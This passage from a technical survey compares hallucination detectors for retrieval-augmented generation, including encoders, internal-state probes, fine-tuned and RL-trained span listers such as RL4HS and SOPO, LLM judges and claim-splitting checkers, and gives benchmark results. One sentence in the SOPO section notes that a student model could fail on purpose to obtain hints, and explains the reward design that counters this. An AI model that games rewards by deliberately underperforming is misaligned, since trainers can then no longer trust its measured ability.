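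where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two representations that point in the same direction. The best pair $(i,j)$ marks the start and end of the matching passage. Training pushes the confidence above 1.4 for supported phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. It needs the usual marked spans, but nobody has to label which part of the context supports which word.

To check a new answer, the detector masks one token at a time. With a single mask $m_t$, the confidence reduces to one similarity:

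$$c(t)=\max_i \operatorname{sim}(m_t,d_i),\qquad \text{flag token } t \text{ if } c(t)<0.68$$

Yamada and Arase chose a threshold of 0.68 because it gave the best F1 on 1,000 examples held back from training. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, the detector flags the word only when all of those tokens fall below the threshold.

On RAGTruth's questions, the method has a span-F1 of 54.8, about ten points below LettuceDetect's. It finds more of the marked characters (82.7% against 62.1%), but only 40.9% of the characters it flags are marked. On summaries, its span-F1 is 40.3 and its recall is 38.0%, only slightly higher than LettuceDetect's recall. It might suit a service where a person reviews every flag and missing a fault is serious, though it would still miss most faults in summaries.

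Yamada and Arase attribute the method's low recall on contradictions to the fact that the context usually contains text closely related to a contradiction. A more basic problem is that the encoder's input leaves out the word being checked, so the confidence cannot depend on that word. If "30" and "60" are each a single token, they get the same score in "within … days with a receipt", and the policy's "30" fits the gap well in both cases. The detector can catch such an error only if the surrounding words reveal it.

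Changing the threshold would be a hard way to fix this. In one of their examples, a source says that a pharmacists' association opposes certain laws, but the answer says that it "urged" them. The confidence for "urged" is 0.787, so the detector accepts it. In another answer, "found" correctly paraphrases "located" in the source but has a confidence of only 0.723. Any threshold high enough to flag "urged" would also flag "found".

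The matching context token serves as evidence even when the detector's verdict is wrong. For "urged", the detector points to "oppose", which would show a reader the mistake. One of the two researchers rated these matches for 700 words. Of the 588 supported words, the detector matched 188 with the exact evidence and 267 with a token in a relevant sentence, so the match was useful for 77%. It was useful for only five of the 41 contradicted words, mainly because the detector failed to flag 32 of them and the rating scheme gave no credit for unflagged contradictions.

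Checking is also slow because the encoder rereads the context and answer for each token. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes, compared with one for LettuceDetect.

### Reading a model's internal states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. The model also computes *attention weights*, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a family of detectors that check these internal representations for signs of unfaithful text.

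Some token-level detectors need access to the internal layers of the model that writes the answers. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) attaches a small classifier to a middle layer of that model and trains both together, so the system can score each token as the model writes it. On the paper's own test data, this training also cut the hallucination rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 57.0% to 13.3%. Operators who use a closed model through a paid API can't use this method.

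CORTEX avoids that restriction by using a second model, which only reads the finished answer. The second model must expose its hidden states and attention weights, but the answer can come from any system. Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

CORTEX runs the answer through the second model twice, with and without the retrieved documents in the prompt. For each answer token $i$, it subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other:

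$$\Delta h_i=h_i^{\text{with}}-h_i^{\text{without}}$$

In the returns answer, the policy should have a clear effect on "receipt", which it mentions, and less on "shipping", which it doesn't. The "60" is harder to classify because the policy's "30" should affect that token too, so CORTEX has to learn to distinguish the effect of support from that of conflict.

A token can also depend on the documents indirectly. For example, an answer might state the 30-day limit and then use it to work out the last possible return date. The date follows from earlier words in the answer, so the documents may have little direct effect on it. CORTEX therefore also calculates how much of the change is not explained by the earlier answer tokens:

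$$c_i=\Delta h_i-\sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to the earlier answer token $j$. A small neural network, trained on labelled tokens, turns $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$ into a score between 0 and 1.

The last step smooths the scores, because annotators usually mark several words in a row. It recalculates each token's score from the whole sequence, assuming that two neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993. This suits long spans but can erase short ones. For example, if "60" scores 0.94 in a long run of tokens that each score 0.1, smoothing lowers its score to about 0.001. That is still higher than its neighbours' smoothed scores, but no ordinary threshold would flag it. For verdicts on whole answers, Furumai and colleagues set the same-label probability to 0.93 instead, which would leave "60" at about 0.10.

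The two reported ranking measures do not require choosing a threshold. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty token scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Average precision* (AP) averages the precision as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the faults. Guessing gives an AP equal to the share of faulty tokens, which is about 0.05 on RAGTruth's questions. A high AP is harder to achieve here than a high AUROC, because false alarms can outnumber such rare faults.

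With Qwen3-8B as the second model, CORTEX has an AP of 0.594 and an AUROC of 0.937 on those questions. The strongest competitor is RAGLens, the detector from *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, with an AP of 0.458 and an AUROC of 0.908. Part of the gap comes from the smoothing, since applying it to RAGLens's scores raises their AP to 0.507. Within CORTEX, $\Delta h_i$ alone gives an AP of 0.473, adding $c_i$ raises it to 0.534, and smoothing raises it to 0.594.

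These results show that comparing the two runs adds useful information. They don't show that CORTEX is better than LettuceDetect, because Furumai and colleagues compared it only with other methods based on a model's probabilities or internal states and reported no span-F1. CORTEX also needs two passes through a much larger model.

*LUMINA* makes a similar comparison without training a classifier. It measures how much the model's predictions change when random documents replace the retrieved ones, and how late in the model's layers its prediction of the next word settles. If the predictions change little and settle late, this suggests that the model is relying on memory. LUMINA also works on answers from other models, but its published results are for whole answers.

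### New data and new answering models

A detector can score well on RAGTruth, as on HaluEval, without checking the source. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents good evidence of this for detectors that use internal states. In the RAGTruth answers it examines, which come from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 86% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

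A rule that ignores the answer and flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712 for whole answers. ReDeEP, then a leading detector based on internal states, has 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. The rule can't distinguish between answers within a single task, and there the first version of ReDeEP drops to 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, which is worse than guessing.

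Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All five had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance. Most results were also poor when they trained the detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another.

The first criticism applies less to CORTEX, since Furumai and colleagues used only RAGTruth's questions. But they trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the second criticism remains unanswered. LUMINA's AUROC on answers from the same Llama 2 model is 0.765 over all three tasks, not far above the simple rule's. Its AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG, which contains only questions, is more convincing.

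Detectors that read only text can have the same problem, as LettuceDetect's result on code and Luna's on financial questions show. A version of Luna trained on general and biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.64 on financial ones, which often require reasoning over tables, while a version also trained on financial data reached 0.82. The first version still did better than most competing methods in other subject areas it hadn't been trained on.

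Two papers from October 2026 offer partial solutions. *LEMON* addresses one reason detectors fail on a new answering model, which is that an attention component that signals hallucination in one model may do something else in another. Its detector treats the components within a layer as interchangeable, so it can't rely on their positions. The researchers tested it on each of six models after training it on the other five. Its mean token-level AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.514 for a classifier trained on hidden states and 0.598 for a method that uses only the answering model's token probabilities.

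The detector did almost as well on Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, scoring 0.677 with models it had not seen. This is evidence that a signal in the internal states can transfer to new data, but the signal is weak, since the detector would still rate a supported token as more suspect than a faulty one about a third of the time. The detector also needs the answering model's attention weights, which closed models don't provide.

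Rathmayr and colleagues instead use a separate model to read the finished answer, as CORTEX does. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the answer and train a linear classifier on the result. On RAGTruth, the AUROC for whole answers is 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which model reads the answer. It stays between 0.770 and 0.880 within each task, so the classifier must be using more than the differences between tasks. The AUROC falls by only about 0.02 on answers from a model left out of training. Training and testing both used RAGTruth, so this result doesn't show how well the classifier works on new kinds of documents.

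This classifier improves LettuceDetect's classification of whole answers, though it can't locate faults within them. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised LettuceDetect's AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924 and its F1 from 0.792 to 0.820, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the best combination using the test set, but they estimate that this inflated the F1 by only 0.007. The best combination takes at least 198 milliseconds per answer, compared with 81 for LettuceDetect alone.

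## Language models that list the unsupported passages

Unlike a token classifier, a generative detector can explain each fault or reason step by step before deciding, because it writes its findings as text. Kovács and colleagues instruct theirs to quote every unsupported passage verbatim and to reply only in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For the returns answer, a perfect reply would be:

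```
{"hallucinated_spans": [
  {"text": "60", "category": "contradiction",
   "subcategory": "numerical"},
  {"text": "Section 9", "category": "fabricated_reference",
   "subcategory": "section"},
  {"text": "shipping is free", "category": "unsupported_addition",
   "subcategory": "claim"}
]}
```

If the whole answer is supported, the list is empty. For code answers, Kovács and colleagues also request a short explanation of each listed span in the training prompt. They include this request even when the code answer has no unsupported spans, because otherwise the detector could learn to treat the request as a sign of a fault.

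### From quotations to positions

Both Kovács and colleagues and Su and colleagues locate the passages by searching the answer for each quotation. The search fails if the model has changed the wording, corrected a typo or used a different style of quotation mark. If the model writes "free shipping" where the answer has "shipping is free", it has found the fault, but the program has no span to report, and span-F1 drops from 1.00 to 0.58. The program should treat a failed search differently from an empty list, for example by asking the model again or looking for the closest match. Otherwise, an answer whose only flagged passage was misquoted will appear to have no unsupported passages. In a small test of reasoning models as judges, Kovács and colleagues found that the models misquoted code answers written as editing instructions, such as "in file X, replace Y with Z".

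Repeated text causes a different problem. Suppose the policy allows 30 days for returns and keeps gift cards valid for 60, and the answer is:

> Gift cards stay valid for 60 days, and you can return items within 60 days.

Only the second "60" is wrong. If the model quotes "60" and the program takes the first match, the program highlights the correct figure and misses the wrong one. Flagging both matches gives a span-F1 of 0.67. The model could quote "within 60" instead, which occurs only once, but the extra characters lower the score to 0.36. A separate field for the surrounding words would let the program find the right "60" and still mark only two characters. The formats described here have no such field. The problem is probably worst in code, because one function may use the same variable name a dozen times.

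### General models with a prompt

The simplest option is an LLM judge. The table shows how several of OpenAI's models scored on RAGTruth, out of 100.

| Model | Published | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 32.8 | 67.7 | 44.2 |
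| GPT-5 | 2025 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |

The first two rows come from Niu and colleagues. Su and colleagues tested the other four models in October 2025, and *SOPO* recalculated those models' overall scores by pooling the three tasks. The table shows a trend, but all six models are old by late-2026 standards, and the newest models may well score higher.

GPT-4 Turbo was close to useless for judging whether business descriptions were faulty. It flagged 100% of the faulty descriptions in the test set, but only 64.3% of the descriptions it flagged were faulty. Faulty descriptions made up the same share of the whole set (579 of 900), so it must have flagged practically all 900.

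The later models are more selective, but all except GPT-4o-mini still flag far more than the annotators marked. Larger models are not reliably better judges. Qwen3-4B-2507, an open reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, scores 43.6 in *SOPO*, slightly above GPT-5. QwQ-32B, which has eight times as many parameters, averages only 15.3 in the tests by Su and colleagues because it finds just 9% of the marked characters.

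Su and colleagues tested whether writing numbered reasoning steps first helps models list unsupported passages, which requires picking out each claim and comparing it with the context. With one attempt per answer, the average span-F1 of Qwen2.5-7B was 16.0 without the steps and 16.2 with them, while that of the larger Qwen2.5-14B fell from 29.4 to 27.3.

But reasoning did much better than direct answering when the researchers sampled up to 100 attempts and kept the one closest to the gold spans, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. An operator can't use this method, because choosing the best attempt requires the gold spans. Reasoning may also lead partly because it produces more varied lists, which makes a lucky match more likely. Still, the models could evidently produce good lists some of the time, and training might make them do so more often.

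### Fine-tuning on marked answers

*Supervised* fine-tuning pairs each answer with the correct list. If $x$ is the prompt with the context and answer, and $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the tokens of the correct list, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(w_k\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the correct tokens before it.

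In 2024, Niu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way for one epoch on the RAGTruth training data, using four A100 GPUs. The model's span-F1 was 52.7, almost twice GPT-4 Turbo's. The gain came from its precision of 55.6%, since its recall of 50.2% was lower than GPT-4 Turbo's. The training therefore mainly taught the model not to list supported text as unsupported.

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, the detector that Kovács and colleagues published in July 2026, is much smaller and covers more kinds of material. They trained it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix $W$:

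$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. Kovács and colleagues set $r=32$ and $\alpha=64$. With $r=32$, adapting a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix means training 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million. They went through the training examples twice, using the same prompt for every source.

The next table compares its span-F1 with that of two other generative models. LFM2.5-8B had the same fine-tuning, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was prompted without fine-tuning.

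| Source | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | LFM2.5-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| README files | 0.866 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.670 | 0.602 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | 0.714 | not tested |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.331 |
| Code | 0.602 | 0.507 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.557 | not tested |
| All | 0.689 | 0.650 | not tested |

The combined score of 0.689 probably overstates how well the detector would work on an ordinary RAG assistant's answers. Its three highest scores are on documents with inserted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Its lowest score, 0.574, is on RAGTruth, the only source with natural errors in answers written from supplied documents. That is slightly below the score of the larger of the original LettuceDetect encoders, which was trained only on RAGTruth. The detector does better than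 that encoder at classifying whole RAGTruth answers, with an answer-level F1 of 81.8 against 79.2.

The detector's mean IoU across PsiloQA's 14 languages is 0.689, compared with 0.623 for the encoder trained in the PsiloQA paper and 0.383 for a 32-billion-parameter judge given a few worked examples.

### Code that a general model wrongly flags

The gap between trained detectors and judges is widest on code. Kovács and colleagues also tested Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, and tried both judges with a prompt written for code.

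| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general prompt | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.186 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, code prompt | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code prompt | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 |

With the general prompt, Nemotron found more of the faulty characters than the trained detector did, but about nine in ten of the characters it flagged were not faulty. Most often, it flagged correct new code as fabricated.

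The general prompt partly encourages this mistake. It describes the context as "the only trusted evidence" and defines a hallucinated span as one the context does not support. A newly written line is not in the repository, so a judge that applies the definition literally will flag it, even if the line does what the developer requested. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B received the same definition, but it was also trained on thousands of correct repairs with an empty list as the target.

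A better prompt should therefore help, but the code prompt raised the score only from 0.186 to 0.216. This is good evidence that one badly worded definition isn't the whole problem. Worked examples might still bring a larger improvement, since neither judge received any. The judges also treated missing parts of a shortened context as proof that a reference was invented, and a prompt could explicitly warn against this.

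Detectors built for whole answers failed similarly. Kovács and colleagues tested four, and the best, MiniCheck-7B, scored an answer-level F1 of 0.67 by flagging every answer. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B scored 0.835.

Most of the errors the detector still misses depend on what the developer intended. For example, a wrong field name may be a real name from the same repository, so the code looks valid and a search for invented names finds nothing. The detector has to work out from the request which field the developer meant.

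### Rewarding good spans

The loss used in supervised fine-tuning compares tokens, so it penalises a model for listing the right passages in a different order and ignores how much a wrong quotation overlaps the right one. Fine-tuning also needs a written example of everything the model should produce. RAGTruth has marked spans but no reasoning steps, so fine-tuning on it can't directly teach a model how to reason about those spans.

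Reinforcement learning avoids both. The model writes its own reasoning and list, a program scores only the list, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Su and colleagues call their version RL4HS. They used a method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same example and compares them with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is

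$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, and the clipping limits how much any one update can change.

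The reward is span-F1, or 1 for a correct empty list, which pushes the model to flag too little. In an invented example, the model checks a clean answer 16 times and a faulty one 16 times, and returns an empty list half the time for each.

On the clean answer, the eight empty lists score 1 and the other eight score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for empty lists and −1 for the others. On the faulty answer, the empty lists score 0. Of the other eight attempts, suppose four mark the wrong passages and also score 0, while four overlap the fault and score 0.5. The mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.217. Attempts that scored 0 have an advantage of −0.58 and those that scored 0.5 have +1.73, so the average advantage for non-empty lists is +0.58.

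| Attempt | Clean answer | Faulty answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.21 |
| Non-empty list | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.21 |

Empty lists do better overall even though they are right on only one of the two answers. An empty list on a faulty answer is penalized only slightly, because many of the alternatives also score 0. If all eight non-empty lists had scored 0.5, the advantages would have been −1 and +1, and the two columns would have cancelled. The bias is therefore a problem mainly for a detector that is still bad at finding spans. Su and colleagues measured the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B before training, on all three RAGTruth tasks. As training continued, precision stayed high and recall fell.

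The obvious correction is to pay less for a correct empty list, say $\gamma$ instead of 1. In GRPO this changes nothing. If a share $p$ of the attempts at a clean answer are empty, the mean reward is $\gamma p$ and the standard deviation is $\gamma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an empty list has the advantage

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma p}{\gamma\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

and $\gamma$ has cancelled out. Su and colleagues instead multiply the advantages on clean answers by 0.5 after the division. In the example, the first column becomes +0.50 and −0.50, and the averages become −0.04 for empty lists and +0.04 for the others, which is nearly neutral. They chose 0.5 by testing on held-back data.

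They also tried a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller reward does have an effect. The table gives averages over the three tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| No division, $\gamma=1$ | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| No division, $\gamma=0.5$ | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| No division, $\gamma=0.1$ | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
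| GRPO, advantages on clean answers halved | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |

Lowering the reward raises recall in this variant, but precision falls so much that span-F1 hardly improves. Halving the advantage gives the best result, 1.7 points above plain GRPO, but the standard deviations that Su and colleagues report imply an uncertainty of roughly 1.7 points in that difference. When *SOPO* repeated the comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages over ten test runs were 59.75 with halving and 59.49 without. Halving seems to move the balance from precision towards recall, which an operator may want, without making the detector much better overall.

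The benefit of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning is clearer. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.1 to 55.9, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.4 to 58.3. Su and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs and 16 attempts per example.

They describe the reasoning that the model learned as "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded", but one of their examples makes this doubtful. A generated article says that a restaurant offers catering, which the restaurant's record doesn't list. The trained model correctly flags "catering services", but its reasoning mentions "potential candidates of typo or misinterpretation" and accepts a "cozy atmosphere" as consistent with the data, though the record doesn't describe the place that way. In another example, the model's reasoning goes wrong when it converts opening hours from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. The flags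 may be useful, but the reasoning shouldn't be shown to users as an explanation without further checks.

### A teacher that asks questions

GRPO learns nothing from an example when every attempt gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. This happens on hard examples, where every attempt scores 0. Sampling more attempts might eventually produce a success, but it wastes computation on easy examples, where every attempt is already right.

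SOPO, published in October 2026, addresses this by giving the model hints during training. *SOPO* describes the following loop:

1. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes reasoning steps and a list of passages.
2. A program computes the list's span-F1. If it is at least 0.6, the attempt ends. Demanding a perfect match would teach the student to copy mistakes in the labels.
3. Otherwise, with a probability of 60%, a larger teacher model responds. The teacher can see the correct list but must not reveal it. It points out the first step that went wrong and asks a question about the context.
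4. The student tries again, up to a maximum of six turns.

For the returns answer, the teacher might write that the returns window was accepted too quickly in Step 1 and ask how many days the policy allows. The student still has to compare the numbers itself.

A student could exploit this by failing on purpose to get a hint. The reward is therefore the average span-F1 over all $k$ turns, multiplied by a factor that falls with each extra turn:

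$$R=\max\bigl(0,\ 1-0.2\,(k-1)\bigr)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}r_t$$

A student that scores 0.2, receives a hint and then scores 0.8 has an average of 0.5 and a final reward of 0.40. It would have earned 0.50 if it had scored 0.5 at the first attempt. A student that recovers after a hint still earns more than one that fails, so the model can learn from a hard example.

*SOPO* applies its factor before GRPO compares the attempts. It criticises RL4HS for scaling afterwards, because the advantages in a group may then no longer average zero, which can destabilise training. This objection is right for a factor that differs between attempts in the same group, as SOPO's does, and training did become unstable when the researchers applied their own factor afterwards. It doesn't seem to apply to RL4HS if the halving depends on whether the answer is really clean, because all attempts at a clean answer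 then have the same factor and their advantages still average zero.

After training, the detector works alone, in a single turn. Its span-F1 on RAGTruth is 63.3, against 58.9 for the larger original LettuceDetect encoder. Most of the improvement over the untrained student came before any hints:

| Stage | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 43.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.7 |
| After fine-tuning and GRPO | 60.2 |
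| After fine-tuning and SOPO | 63.3 |

The fine-tuning used 5,090 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote several reasoned responses to each, and the researchers kept those with the highest span-F1. Fine-tuning alone gives about three-quarters of the total gain, so a team with a limited budget could stop there.

SOPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.85 points over ten test runs, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 6.57. The interval covers variation in the test answers and in the model's sampling, but each method had only one full training run, so luck in training could account for part of the lead. Extra computation explains little of the lead, since an earlier version of the SOPO model, saved when it had used about as much computation as GRPO, averaged 62.96.

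Changing the teacher's feedback changed the result:

| Feedback | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and question | 63.3 |
| Question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and question, with facts revealed | 61.7 |
| Brief instruction, such as "check the numbers again" | 60.8 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |

The question seems to matter most. Analysis alone did slightly worse than GRPO with no teacher. Revealing facts gave almost the same reward by the end of training but a lower test score, presumably because the student relied on the facts instead of learning to find them. Each version was trained only once, so the one-point differences could be chance.

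The paper also claims that analysis helps greatly with certain very short faults, with a mean span-F1 of 0.557 against 0.402 for questions alone. But that group covers only half a percent of the length distribution, so it includes at most about 14 of the 2,700 test answers. The full method made little difference for wrong numbers and dates, which are even shorter.

The teacher doesn't need to be large. The best had 80 billion parameters, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher still brought the student to 62.2. Since the teacher is given the correct list, it only has to explain a known mistake. Training the student to imitate complete reasoning written by the 80-billion-parameter model worked much worse, lowering its score from 58.7 after the first fine-tuning to an average of 50.1.

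Training with SOPO took 316 GPU-hours on A800 GPUs, compared with 286 for GRPO. The trained detector averages 751 tokens per answer instead of 1,250, and the reported latency falls from 478 to 254 milliseconds. These latencies were measured with 32 requests running at once and are probably total time divided by the number of answers, because generating 751 tokens in 254 milliseconds would mean about 3,000 tokens a second. If so, a user would wait around eight seconds for a single check, while an encoder needs less than a tenth of a second. A reasoning detector is therefore easier to justify for reviewing stored answers than for live chat.

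### Do small trained detectors beat large general models?

On the published RAGTruth scores, SOPO's 4-billion-parameter model clearly outperforms the general models. Its span-F1 is 63.3, compared with 51.8 for o3, the best general model in the comparison. But the general models tend to find more of the marked characters. GPT-5, for example, found 71.1% of them, and SOPO found 59.8%. GPT-5's precision is lower, at 30.7% compared with SOPO's 67.3%, but RAGTruth's missing labels affect precision more than the other measures.

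Relatively few missing labels would reverse the detectors' ranking. For every 100 characters that the annotators marked, GPT-5 flagged about 232, of which 71 were marked and 161 were not. SOPO flagged 89, of which 60 were marked. If 28 of GPT-5's 161 unmarked characters were real faults that SOPO missed, the two detectors would have the same span-F1. Those 28 characters are only 17% of GPT-5's apparent false alarms, and the equivalent figure for o3 is 16%. If SOPO's unmarked flags were right equally often, and GPT-5 had flagged the same faults, GPT-5's break-even point would be about 23%.

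Rechecks of RAGTruth have at least tripled the number of marked spans, so a figure in that range is plausible but far from certain, because many of the added spans are debatable and GPT-5 may have flagged other passages. Scoring both detectors on the new labels would be a better test, though a language model helped produce one of the new sets, which could favour language-model judges.

The trained detectors also had the advantage of learning the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples. These conventions include RAGTruth's treatment of empty fields, how much text to mark, and any habit of leaving certain faults unmarked. Niu and colleagues included the rule on empty fields in their prompts for GPT-4 Turbo. Su and colleagues prompted GPT-5 and o3 to find "hallucinations" without defining the word or specifying how much text to quote, and overlong quotations lower precision.

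Some of this advantage disappears on a new task. Su and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter detector on two of RAGTruth's tasks and tested it on the third. It did better than GPT-4o-mini, but they call it only "competitive" with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The test still favours the detector, because the same annotators marked all three tasks.

Tests with inserted errors depend much less on what annotators overlooked. In these tests, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B still leads gpt-oss-120b by 0.20 on README files and 0.16 on Wikipedia articles, so the missing labels in RAGTruth can't fully explain its lead. But the detector had trained on errors from the same generator as the test errors, and gpt-oss-120b was already well behind the strongest models when Kovács and colleagues tested it.

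The code results are the most convincing, because the clean answers are developers' own repairs and people reviewed the disputed examples. Incomplete labels are therefore unlikely to explain cases where a judge flags large parts of a correct repair. A few imprecise passage boundaries also cannot explain a lead of almost 0.4 over a model with 550 billion parameters.

A small trained detector is a sensible choice for a team that has labelled examples of the material it wants to check, especially if that material is code. The case for one is much weaker for a new kind of document with no labelled examples. A current general model may do as well or better if its prompt states the labelling rules, asks for the shortest faulty passage and includes a few worked examples. To compare the two, the team can run both on a few hundred of its own answers and have people judge the flags on which they disagree,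 without knowing which detector produced each flag.

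## Checking claims and references one at a time

A program can check an answer one claim at a time. It splits the answer into self-contained claims, searches the context for evidence about each one, decides whether the evidence entails or contradicts the claim, and marks the part of the answer that the claim came from. A general model that lists unsupported passages in one reply has to do all of this at once. The claim-by-claim method requires no training on labelled spans, so a team can try it on a new kind of document straight away. Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, works this way and normally uses GPT-4o mini for both splitting and judging.

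Their example concerns the rules for a free trial. In shortened form, the context has four sentences:

1. The promotional extension is only for the free-trial plan.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

RT4CHART splits the answer, which is one long sentence, into five claims. The splitting model gets the answer but not the context, so the context can't influence how it words the claims. The model has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping one could change what needs checking.

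RT4CHART then divides the context into overlapping chunks. Here each chunk has two sentences and shares one with the next, while in the experiments a chunk has 25 sentences and shares 10. The judge compares every claim with every chunk and calls the claim *baseless* if the chunk neither supports nor contradicts it.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Combined | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
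| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Baseless | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Entailed |
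| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |

RT4CHART combines the verdicts by calling a claim contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, entailed if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and baseless if no chunk does either. This rule fails in the opposite way from Luna's. Given a current returns policy and an outdated copy with a different number of days, Luna may accept both numbers, while RT4CHART's rule marks both as contradicted.

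In a second pass, the judge reads the full context and finds the evidence for each claim again. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt mentions that chunk as a hint. This pass finds support for the fourth claim, which the first pass missed because no chunk contains all three of the sentences needed. Sentence 1 ties the extension to the free trial, sentence 2 limits it to verified new users, and sentence 4 gives its length. Email support appears nowhere in the context, so that claim stays baseless. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim ends up contradicted or baseless.

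### How much the extra steps help

Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on the two relabelled versions of RAGTruth.

| Test set | Scored on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | Whole answers | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth++ | Spans | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.404 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Whole answers | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Spans | 0.399 | 0.586 | 0.475 |

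RT4CHART's F1 of 0.845 beats every competitor Yu and colleagues tried. However, flagging every answer would score about 0.75, because the new labels in RAGTruth-Enhance make roughly 60% of the answers faulty. The best competing method, a commercial score from Vectara, falls below that with an F1 of 0.724. With the open model GLM-4.7 as judge, RT4CHART scores 0.795, with a recall of 0.992 and a precision of 0.663, which means that it flags about nine in ten answers. Yu and colleagues call the results stable across judges, but a detector that flags nearly everything is of little use for choosing which answers to review.

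They also asked GPT-4o mini to list the faulty spans with a single prompt, without splitting the answer. On RAGTruth++, this recognised faulty answers nearly as well as the full method (answer-level F1 of 0.727 against 0.776) but was much worse at locating the faulty spans (span-F1 of 0.081 against 0.404).

That gap probably overstates what claim splitting adds. When Su and colleagues prompted the same model on RAGTruth's original labels, it reached a span-F1 of 0.324. The labels differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but 0.081 is low enough to suggest a problem with the prompt or with matching the model's quotations to the answer. A stronger prompt would make a fairer comparison.

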